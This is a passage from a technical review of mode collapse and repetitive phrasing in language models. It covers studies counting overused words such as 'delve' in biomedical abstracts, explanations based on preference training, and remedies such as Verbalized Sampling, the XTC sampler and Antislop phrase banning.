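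Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the paper's comparison with unrelated prompts and built a stricter comparison from the original answers. They paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often. Two answers can therefore have a similarity of 0.8 without sharing an idea.

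In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, models wrote metaphors about time, and their answers seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, and the others included sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Most answers use the same comparison, but a different prompt might bring out other comparisons more often.

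Neither study has a human baseline, which matters because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. *CogGym* (2026) compared models with people on cognitive experiments, which ask different kinds of question, and found that sampled model answers varied markedly less than people's.

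### Competing explanations

Zhang and colleagues trace mode collapse to raters who prefer familiar text. They write the reward for an answer as

r = q + α log p₀

where q is the answer's true quality, p₀ is its probability under the starting model, and α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Putting this into the formula for ideal preference training from the first section gives

new probability ∝ p₀^γ × exp(q/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

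If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and the answers that were already most likely become more likely. For example, three equally good jokes might have starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3, and cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives 78%, 17% and 5%.

To test whether raters have this preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When an answer's probability advantage over the other answer in its pair was one standard deviation higher, its odds of a better helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high.

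The preference seems real, but its contribution to mode collapse is less certain. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose may be more probable, so part of α may reflect quality. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the total for the whole answer, so they show the direction of the effect but can't be used in the formula to predict its size.

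Training could also reduce variety without any preference for familiar text, by concentrating probability on the highest-scoring answer. Ideal training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in probability (see the first section), so it avoids this only if the reward model gives equally good answers equal scores. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings for each answer and found that reward models agreed less with people on answers of similar quality. This fits the explanation, but correlations usually fall when the items are more alike, so some of the drop would occur with any imperfect judge.

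Kirk and colleagues' results complicate both accounts. In the formula, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, so it should preserve variety. But when they raised β, both the variety among summaries of the same post and the quality of the summaries fell. They also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from a model that had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied as that model's ordinary ones by the lexical and semantic measures. The reward model's scoring alone therefore doesn't explain why summaries of different posts became more alike, and the process of reinforcement learning must also contribute.

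A third explanation is the use of chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. *Verbalized Sampling* cites work by Longfei Yun and colleagues (2025) that attributes some of the loss to rigid templates. A template might cue the model to use the narrow style of its training examples. But templates can't account for the whole loss, because chatbots give much more varied answers when the wording of the request changes and the template stays the same.

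Training does not always cause mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, for some combinations of model and dataset, outputs were more varied than the target data. Supervised fine-tuning could bring variety closer to the target, whether it started too high or too low.

### Higher temperature and different prompts

Raising the temperature adds little variety when one answer has nearly all the probability. If a model gives one name a probability of 98% and another 2%, a temperature of 2 still leaves the first at 87.5%. Raising the temperature also makes unsuitable tokens more likely throughout the text, and very high temperatures tend to produce incoherent prose.

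*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) tested how language models choose a travel destination from 300 airports. Asking 300 times for one destination yielded only two different destinations, and the answers were similarly concentrated at temperatures of 0.2 and 1. A single request for destinations with probabilities yielded 34 or 35 destinations, with the probabilities spread as widely as if about 16 to 19 destinations were equally likely.

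*Artificial Hivemind* tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are much less likely than the most probable one. Still, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The researchers concluded that users shouldn't have to rely on decoding alone and that training also had to change. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that no one has shown that min-p sampling increases variety, so its failure isn't evidence against other remedies that leave the model unchanged.

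The researchers tested five reworded prompts on 12 topics, and variety, as measured by embeddings, generally rose. One prompt described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers the labelling model could classify to about 34%. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of answers the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled. They did not establish whether the answers were still as good.

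Another approach uses a high temperature only for planning. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes a method that samples a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, then writes the answer at the default temperature. The varied plans lead to varied answers, without the noise that a high temperature would add to the prose.

### Verbalized Sampling

Verbalized Sampling prompts a model for several answers with a probability for each, as in "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities." Even a collapsed model, which tends to repeat one particular joke when asked for a single joke, has to vary its jokes here because the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a set of different ones.

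Zhang and colleagues compared this with requests for one answer and with plain requests for a list. The table gives averages across models, with semantic variety on a scale of 100. Each open question had at least 20 correct answers.

| Measure | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic variety, poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Semantic variety, stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
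| Semantic variety, jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Open questions: share of possible answers found | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Open questions: share of answers correct | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Factual questions: accuracy of top answer | 31.0% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list. Lists without probabilities achieved 59% of the improvement for stories, 66% for poems, 89% for jokes and 95% for open questions. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, they rated jokes from single requests 1.83, those from lists 2.93 and those from lists with probabilities 3.01. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, which were rated 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 respectively.

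Accuracy on factual questions did not fall on average, but Qwen3-235B's dropped from 41.6% to 38.1%. Both kinds of list could also lower the quality of creative writing, especially in smaller models. In larger models, adding a reasoning step avoided this and raised quality. Generating several answers also takes more time and tokens than generating one.

Training a model on more varied generated data can make its answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition maths questions with each method, then trained small models on worked solutions to them. Qwen3-4B scored 40.7% on three maths tests before this training. Its score fell to 34.5% after training on questions from single requests, but rose to 42.1% with questions from plain lists and 45.5% with questions from Verbalized Sampling.

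A 2026 replication found little benefit from the probabilities themselves. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for as many answers as possible to simple questions and measured the share of valid answers the models found. The table shows the results for up to 100 answers.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| User's message, plain list | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| User's message, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
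| System prompt, plain list | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| System prompt, with probabilities | 89.3% | 77.6% |

The last row uses the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, placed in the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message). It did better than asking for a plain list there, but asking for a plain list in the user's message did better still with both models. Asking for a list may be enough for someone who only wants many valid answers.

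Written probabilities are more useful than repeated sampling for predicting how people's answers vary. *CogGym* compared the distribution Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out with the distribution of ten sampled answers. On text experiments, the median distance from the human distribution was 0.11 for the written distribution and 0.29 for the samples. Ten samples only roughly approximate any distribution, which puts repeated sampling at a disadvantage, but the gap is consistent with the other evidence. A 2026 paper describes the problem in its title, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*.

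### Training that rewards variety

Prompts have to be repeated with every request, so some researchers build variety into preference training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. DivPO, by Jack Lanchantin and colleagues, selects training answers that are rare and good. John Joon Young Chung and colleagues give unusual answers more weight in the training objective. CRPO, by Mete Ismayilzada and colleagues, rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

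Selecting for rarity changes which answers training favours. Suppose six of eight answers compare time to a river and score 8 out of 10, one compares it to a pickpocket and scores 7.5, and one compares it to a sandwich and scores 2. Ordinary preference training favours the river. A method that accepts anything above 7 and then favours rarity would choose the pickpocket. Without the quality threshold it might choose the sandwich, so the method still depends on a reward model that scores unfamiliar answers accurately.

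*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a tuned model's layers to their pretrained weights. This made answers to open-ended questions more varied, while a high share of them remained correct. The gains added to those from Verbalized Sampling, since that method changes the request rather than the model.

### When answers should not vary

It is harmless for a model to answer 56 every time someone asks for 7 × 8. If it instead offered five answers with probabilities and a program picked one at random, the user could get a wrong one. For questions with a single correct answer, Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the answer with the highest probability. Variety in the methods a model tries before it settles on an answer may still help with such questions.

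For other tasks, the right amount of variety depends on the purpose. Simulated rolls of a fair die should be evenly spread, and Verbalized Sampling came much closer to this than single requests did. A simulation of survey answers should match the people surveyed, who may mostly agree. Many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word, so a model that repeatedly gives that word may be accurate.

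### Variation in people's writing

If many people have similar models edit their work, their writing may become more alike too. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues studied this in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, using two kinds of evidence. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) summarizes both.

Their series covers more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches. Variability in writing style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and greater use of language models was associated with a continuing decline in the complexity of language. The timing suggests that chatbots contributed, but an observational series can't rule out other causes, such as changes in who was writing or what they wrote about.

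In a separate test, the researchers took texts by people who had completed a questionnaire about their personal traits and compared each text before and after a language model edited it. Predictions of the writers' traits were less accurate when based on the edited versions. Because each comparison used the same writer and original text, the drop in accuracy is much easier to attribute to the editing. The test doesn't show how much of the decline in published writing comes from chatbots, since people can reject or rework a model's edits.

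## Counting overused words and constructions, from 2024

In early 2024, scientists and social media users pointed out that "delve", "intricate" and a few similar words were suddenly common in scientific abstracts. Most people assumed the authors were writing with ChatGPT. No single abstract could prove this, since scientists had always used these words occasionally and many do not disclose using a model. Researchers therefore compared word counts across millions of papers, and later did the same with phrases and grammar.

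### Excess words in biomedical abstracts

When epidemiologists estimate how many people a pandemic has killed, they compare the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, did the same with words. They recorded which words appeared in each of 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they took the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend in a straight line to 2024. They left out 2023 because chatbots might already have affected it. Two measures compare the actual share with the expected one:

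gap = actual share − expected share

ratio = actual share ÷ expected share

In an invented example, 4.0% of abstracts contain a word in 2021 and 4.2% in 2022, so the expected share for 2024 is 4.6%. If the actual share is 7.6%, the gap is 3 percentage points and the ratio is 1.65. The ratio is more useful for finding rare words such as "delves", which had a ratio of 28, and the gap is more useful for common words such as "potential", which had a gap of 5.2 points.

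Vocabulary also changes when scientists take up new subjects. In 2021, during the pandemic, 190 words exceeded the researchers' thresholds, and almost all were content words (words related to a paper's subject), such as the drug name "remdesivir". In 2024, 454 words did, mostly verbs and adjectives that suit any subject, so a new research topic is unlikely to explain them.

The gap gives a lower bound on the share of abstracts that models processed. If 5.2 percentage points more abstracts contain "potential" than expected, models probably processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. This misses processed abstracts that don't contain the word, so Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate group of ten common words, including "crucial", "insights" and "notably", gave 13.4. They concluded that models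 had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024.

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed that this bound was much too low. Let β be the share of papers that a model helped to write. Then

actual = (1 − β) × human + β × model

where "human" is the share of unassisted papers that contain the word and "model" is the share of assisted papers that do. Rearranging gives

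β = (actual − human) / (model − human)

Nobody knows the value of "model", but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least

(actual − human) / (1 − human)

In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained "these", compared with an expected 33%. The old bound is 17%, and the new one is higher, at 17/67 or 25%, because it allows for assisted abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway.

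The bound comes close to the true share if nearly every assisted paper contains at least one word from the group. But if nearly every unassisted paper contains one too, the denominator approaches zero and the estimate becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues tried groups of different sizes, discarded the unstable ones and took the highest remaining bound. In simulations, this bound came within two points of the true share.

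For December 2025, they estimate that models helped with 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers in a large open-access collection. Their estimate for abstracts in 2024 is 31%, more than twice the earlier bound, although the two studies used different collections. In a publisher's survey from mid-2025, over 70% of researchers said they used models for writing, which makes the higher figures more plausible. The estimates cover any detectable assistance, so a paper can count even if a model only polished one paragraph.

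### The unexplained preference for "delve"

These studies measured how far the words had spread but did not explain why models prefer them. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) first listed words to explain. They compared abstracts from 2020 and 2024, excluded words with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron", and kept the 50 with the largest increases. They then had GPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in the new abstracts than in the originals. This comparison removed words such as "mash", which had become ten times as common but which ChatGPT is not known to overuse.

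By their count, "delves" became 68 times as common, compared with the ratio of 28 that Kobak and colleagues found. The figures differ partly because the higher one compares 2024 directly with 2020, while Kobak and colleagues compared 2024 with a projection from earlier years. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, and the projection accounts for that growth.

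Juzek and Ward then looked for a cause. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news text and other likely training material than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so the model was probably not just reproducing their frequency in its training data, though OpenAI has not disclosed that data. Another theory was that raters had passed on words from their own variety of English, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no support for this in a collection of English from several countries, but the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, which is very few for studying a word as rare as "delve".

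They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which have the same architecture. They measured per-word entropy, which they interpret as how unexpected a text is to a model. For the chat version, it was 1.05 on human abstracts and 0.89 on ChatGPT's, while for the base version it was about 1.62 on both. This suggests that the lower entropy on ChatGPT's abstracts comes from the training that turned the base model into a chatbot. The comparison can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training, and the abstracts differed in more than the 21 words.

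Finally, they asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without the words, perhaps because they associated "delve" with chatbots. Some abstracts may also have been worse because GPT-3.5 had to include particular words even where they didn't fit. But Juzek and Ward's 2025 study, described in the first section, found that raters preferred abstracts with more of the overused words. Preference training is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it caused ChatGPT's use of "delve".

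### Phrases and grammar

Counting words from a list cannot reveal habits of grammar. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested six models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, by giving them the first 500 words of human texts and asking for the next 500. They then counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to compare types of text.

According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses (as in "The firm expanded, opening two offices") two to five times as often as people. The models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalizations, which are nouns such as "implementation" that come from verbs or adjectives. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did.

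A small ratio for a common construction can affect more of a text than a huge ratio for a rare word. Suppose people write two participial clauses per 1,000 words and a model writes six. A 1,000-word article by the model then contains four extra clauses. If people use "palpable" once per million words and the model uses it 100 times per million, only about one in ten such articles contains an extra "palpable".

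The journal version, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), reports that these differences were greater in instruction-tuned models than in base models and persisted in larger models.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, found a similar division with a stock phrase. They had 13 models continue 500 British texts from many genres and compared the results with the human continuations. "Testament to" occurred 222 times per million words in the models' texts and 7 times in the human ones. "A testament to the" occurred 163 times per million in the models' texts and never in the human ones, so its over-representation ratio cannot be calculated.

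The phrase was rare or absent in base models but common in instruction-tuned models from several companies. Milička and colleagues suggest that such phrases spread between companies because developers often tune models on text from other models, but they did not test this explanation.

The part-of-speech templates described in the first section are recurring sequences of grammatical categories, regardless of the words used. Shaib and colleagues found most of one model's templates in its pretraining data. But the phrase "testament to" seems to come from later training, so a remedy for one habit may not affect the other.

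Human texts also differ from each other, so a model's difference from human writing has to be measured against that variation. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), Milička and colleagues divided a model's average difference from human text by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive passages of human text. If the average difference is 2 points and the standard error is 0.5, the model's score is 4. Base models generally stayed closer to human style than instruction-tuned models, and models were closer to it in English than in Czech.

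### Telling one model from another

A classifier can combine many weak signals to identify the source of a text. Researchers first collect texts from known models. The simplest classifiers represent each text by its word counts and learn a weight for every combination of word and model. To classify a new text, they add up the weights of its words for each model and pick the model with the highest total. More powerful classifiers also use word order. If a classifier does better than guessing on texts it has not seen, the models must differ in some consistent way.

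Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on their 66 features to tell six models and human writers apart. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Different training data can explain much of the difference between models, but not all of it. When Suzuki and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on the same data, a classifier still identified the source 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even when three models of the same size differed only in their random initial weights, it was right 39.9% of the time, so some of a model's habits arise by chance.

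Models also keep some of their own style when they imitate someone else's. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models write reviews in the style of particular people. When the researchers plotted the reviews by similarity, those from each model formed a separate cluster.

In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue that each model has something like an idiolect, the speech habits of one person. They compared six models from an earlier study with six mostly newer ones on the same prompts. On texts about health misinformation, the frequencies of 150 common words separated the two groups almost completely. The one exception among the newer group, Mistral Nemo, came out in mid-2024. When they ran an old Mistral model twice more, both runs had nearly the same profile, so the differences were not just random variation.

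Models from the same period still differed widely. In the newer group, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 contractions such as "don't" per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini used 1,236. The older Claude Haiku had used 2,550, so usage can also change greatly between versions in the same model family.

These differences make it risky to describe "AI writing" from a single model. Rudnicka and Juzek cite a survey of 44 studies of model-written text, only 15 of which covered more than one model family. The classifiers have a similar limitation. They can only assign text to sources in their training data, so they will attribute a new model's text to one of those sources.

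### Necessary and unnecessary uses

A high count does not show how many of the uses were unnecessary. Wu and colleagues therefore propose two measures for a set of responses from one model, in one language and one subject area:

I = responses that contain the pattern ÷ all responses

U = responses with at least one unwarranted use ÷ all responses

A program can calculate I by searching for the pattern, although detectors of constructions such as "not X but Y" make errors. Annotators have to read each use in context to calculate U. In an invented example, evaluators collect 200 customer-service replies from each of two models and look for "I understand your frustration".

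| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with the phrase | 80 | 50 |
| Replies with an unwarranted use | 20 | 40 |
| I | 40% | 25% |
| U | 10% | 20% |

Model A uses the phrase more often, but mostly with customers who have described a problem. Model B also uses it with customers who ask about opening hours. An evaluator who measured only how often each model uses the phrase would choose the wrong model to correct. The same error can affect ban lists, which developers often build from phrase counts.

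U depends on judgment, so Wu and colleagues recommend giving the annotators examples of appropriate use and reporting how often the annotators agree. Both measures count five uses of a phrase in a response the same as one.

### False positives, length, genre and language

Anyone who tests enough words will find some that look overused by chance. Kobak and colleagues examined 26,657 words, so a test that wrongly flags 1% of words would flag about 267 even if no word's use had changed. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend finding patterns in one sample and testing them in another.

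Searches can also miss real uses. The models in Rudnicka and Juzek's study wrote apostrophes with eight different characters, so a search for "don't" with a straight apostrophe missed some contractions.

Even a real difference between two collections may be little help in classifying a single text. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a statistical model used linguistic features to separate human scientific writing from versions that language models had modified. Its AUC was 0.65, so it would rate a modified text as more likely to be modified than a human one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difficulty is that human writers differ from each other. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) found systematic grammatical differences between *New York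 Times* articles and six models' imitations, but, as Rudnicka and Juzek note, it also found that a human text resembled a model's text more than it resembled another human text.

Longer texts are more likely to contain any given pattern. If a phrase occurs at random, on average once per 1,000 words, about 18% of 200-word answers contain it, compared with 63% of 1,000-word answers. The share of answers containing the phrase would therefore be more than three times as high for a model that writes 1,000-word answers as for one that writes 200-word answers, even though both use the phrase at the same rate.

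Length affected the estimates for biomedical papers too. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of assistance in 54% of complete Methods sections in December 2025. When they took only 255 words from each, the figure fell to 32%. At the same length, the figure for Discussion sections was 68%. They needed equal lengths to tell how much of the difference between sections came from how people use models.

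A result found in one genre can reverse in another. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with models had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote on their own. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that older models writing news used more pronouns and fewer nouns and adjectives than people did. A model can remove many uses of "I" from a personal essay but few from a news report. The models also differed, so genre may not be the whole explanation.

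In languages other than English, models may have different habits and more serious faults. The most common four-word phrase in the models' Czech texts, meaning "and that is the", occurred 346 times per million words, compared with 15 for the most common one in human Czech. But Milička and colleagues traced much of the excess to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had fallen into loops and used the phrase 1,921 times per million words. One faulty model can make a phrase look like a habit of all models. For Chinese, Wu and colleagues warn that translated English word lists work poorly and that counts depend on how software splits the text into words.

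For 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that models helped with 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% of papers from elsewhere. Authors in other countries may use models more because they need more help with English. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may instead use models just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words.

### When people adopt a model's words

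All these comparisons need a human baseline, but chatbots may also influence how people write and speak. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for this influence in 737,083 hours of conversation from unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024, since updated). To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

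In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after the release. It then declined, and in the last six months of the data it was 15% below the expected level, and 35% below across podcasts of all kinds. The decline began around when OpenAI made GPT-4o free and "delve" became widely known as a sign of chatbot writing, so some speakers may have started to avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than expected.

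An experiment with 496 people gives more direct evidence that chatbots can change the words people use. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The synonyms were randomly assigned, so the chatbot caused the difference, though the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

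Changes of this kind would distort the estimates for scientific papers. The bound of 25% from "these" is based on the assumption that 33% of unassisted abstracts would contain the word. If people had started using the word more and the true figure were 38%, the bound would fall to 12/62, or 19%. If they had begun to avoid it and the figure were 28%, the bound would rise to 22/72, or 31%. Holzwarth and colleagues expect these effects to be smaller and slower than direct editing by models, but acknowledge that the projection becomes less reliable each year.

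### Old tells fade and new ones appear

In September 2026 the search-marketing firm Graphite published *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), which compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 written by nine models, including several recent ones. Each model wrote one article on the topic of each human article. Druck looked for "tells", meaning words, phrases and sentence frames that a model used more often than people did. The table compares three of the models with human writers.

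| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 88% fewer | About the same | Far fewer |
| Score for mannered prose | 1.2 times | About 2.5 times | About 2.5 times |
| A typical habit | "Rather than", "not just" and similar: 12 times | "Less X, more Y": 82 times | "Absolutely", "highly" and similar: 13 times |

Druck found nearly 13,000 tells, 65% of them in only one model family. The total depends on how much more often than humans a model must use a phrase for it to count as a tell, so the changes between versions are more informative. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models shared only 45% of their combined tells. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

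Well-known tells, such as "delve" and "landscape", have become weaker. Across the model families, the average strength of 11 of them fell by 21% to 50%. Astra used well-known tells 29% less often than people did, so a detector that relied on them would rate Astra's articles as less machine-like than human ones. Yakura and colleagues also found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier GPT models.

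Graphite sells services that help companies appear in search results and chatbot answers, so it has a commercial interest in how AI-written articles are received. It has released the articles and the list of tells, so other researchers can check its counts. The results cover only articles, and the same models may have other habits in conversation or fiction.

Newer models did not consistently write more like people either. Druck also compared the frequencies of all words, not just the tells. By this measure, Claude Opus 5 was closer to human writing than Claude Opus 4, but GPT-6 Astra was further from it than GPT-4.1.

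## Blocking overused phrases by sampling and fine-tuning, from 2024

Once researchers know which phrases a model overuses, they can try to block them. The simplest way is to ban tokens. Before choosing each token, the decoder subtracts a large number, such as 100, from the logits of the banned tokens, which makes their probabilities practically zero.

Banning a token works for a word that is a single token, but many words consist of several. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". The decoder picks one token at a time, so banning the word means blocking the token "cat", which also blocks the word "cat" itself and every other word that starts with that token. The problem is worse for phrases, since blocking "voice barely above a whisper" this way would stop the model from ever writing "voice".

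Token banning does more damage as the list of banned phrases grows. Paech and colleagues banned up to 8,000 words and phrases in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and had GPT-5 score the resulting stories out of 100. The unmodified model scored 67.8. Banning 8,000 words and phrases by token lowered the score to 28, and the stories contained misspellings, broken grammar and severe repetition.

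### Excluding the most likely tokens

In August 2024, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who also wrote the DRY sampler to prevent loops, proposed a remedy that needs no list of overused phrases. Writing as p-e-w (2024) in *Exclude Top Choices (XTC)*, he pointed out that existing samplers either remove unlikely tokens or flatten the whole distribution, so the most likely token stays the most likely, whereas XTC sometimes removes it.

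At each step, the sampler lists the tokens whose probability reaches a threshold, usually 10%. If there are fewer than two, it does nothing. Otherwise it has a set chance, usually 50%, of removing all of them except the least likely. Weidmann's example is a sentence that begins "shivers down her". The table assumes that no token other than the first two reaches 10%.

| Next token | Original probability | When XTC acts |
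|---|---|---|
| spine | 71% | 0% |
| back | 12% | 41% |
| All others together | 17% | 59% |

XTC also makes unlikely tokens more probable, so Weidmann recommends discarding the least likely ones before applying it. After "2 + 2 =", only "4" should reach the threshold, so XTC doesn't remove it.

XTC can remove a correct token when a wrong one also passes the threshold. In the discussion of Weidmann's proposal, another programmer gave the example of a right token with a probability of 85% and a wrong one with 11%. A user who tried XTC with a large Mistral model reported better creative writing but frequent mistakes such as "He got out of the car and drove off." Another found that replies ran on too long, probably because XTC had removed the token that ends a reply. Weidmann had seen no such problems at his recommended settings and suggested a higher threshold for models whose top choices are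 close in probability.

*XTC* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the method that can exempt the end-of-reply token from removal. In the study, 150 paid raters compared pairs of texts that Gemma 3 27B wrote for 100 creative prompts. They found the XTC text more creative in 62.3% of comparisons and the ordinary text in 21.0%. They judged the quality of the XTC text at least as good in 84.4%.

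XTC also only slightly reduced how well a model followed instructions. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B complied fully with 81.2% of prompts normally and 79.5% with XTC. Raising the temperature enough to get a similar gain in variety lowered the figure to 72.4%. However, XTC acted on at most half of its opportunities in that test, while the human raters saw texts in which it acted on all of them. The creativity gain and the small drop in compliance were therefore measured at different settings and on different models. For tasks with exact answers, XTC has to act much less often. The share of working programs fell significantly once it acted on more than 15% of its opportunities, and Weidmann and colleagues put the limit for extracting structured data at 20%.

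XTC has no information about which phrases a model overuses. It removes a likely token even if people would use it just as often, and it misses an overused phrase that begins with a token below the threshold. It can also replace one repeated phrase with another. If "back" replaces "spine" in every story, the stories are still alike, and Weidmann conceded that "shivers down her back" might be no better. In his demonstration, the overused fantasy name "Eldoria" became "Eldrida". Weidmann and colleagues state that XTC cannot correct sameness across many texts when that sameness comes from training.

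### Profiling a model against human text

*Antislop*, which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, starts by identifying what a particular model overuses. Paech and colleagues have the model write 2,000 stories from Reddit prompts and calculate the over-representation ratio of each word and each two- and three-word sequence. They drop common function words first, so "voice barely above a whisper" becomes "voice barely whisper".

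In Gemma 3 12B's stories, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent as in human text, and the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent. The ratio for "Elara" is so high partly because people rarely write the name. The researchers separately profiled 67 models, ignoring any pattern that occurred in fewer than three prompts so that one story with a much-repeated name could not distort the results. "Flickered" was among the 120 most over-represented words for 98.5% of the models, and "voice barely whisper" was among the top 40 three-word sequences for 68.7%.

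The baseline for sequences combines stories from Reddit with old books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so it is close to the genre. For single words, Paech and colleagues used wordfreq, a software library of general word frequencies. The list of the most commonly overused words includes "nodded" and "whispered", which human novelists also use more often than people in general do, so some of the banned words may be ordinary features of fiction. The program lets users exempt words, and Paech and colleagues recommend that someone check a list before using it.

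For the list of 2,000 patterns, the program took the 1,000 most over-represented words, 500 two-word sequences and 500 three-word sequences. It can profile the model again with the bans active to find overused patterns that appear once the old ones are blocked. In the published settings for this list, however, later rounds add no new patterns.

Any list of overused phrases goes out of date and applies to one kind of writing. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 recent models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. In all four, the median model used "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people did. Banning those words would gain nothing in most of these models and might block a legitimate use.

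### Backtracking and soft bans

The Antislop sampler avoids the "catatonic" problem by waiting until the model has written the whole banned phrase. The model can write "voice" freely, but if it completes "voice barely above a whisper", the sampler returns to the position of "voice", lowers that token's probability at that position only, and draws again.

The sampler replaces the token's probability p with

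p × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At 0 the ban has no effect, and at 1 it divides the probability by ten billion. The sampler then applies min-p sampling, with the cutoff set as a fraction of the most likely token's probability. An earlier program, ExLlamaV2, used similar backtracking, but it banned phrases outright.

Paech and colleagues use a request for an essay on tapestry weaving to show why a softer ban can be useful. "Tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2 and the min-p fraction is 0.1. After beginning "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely token, "Mural", a probability of 0.0005.

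1. The model writes "Tapestry", and the sampler goes back.
2. It multiplies 0.99 by 10⁻², which gives 0.0099.
3. "Mural" now has 0.0005 / 0.0099, or about 5%, of the top token's probability. This is below the 10% limit, so min-p discards it.
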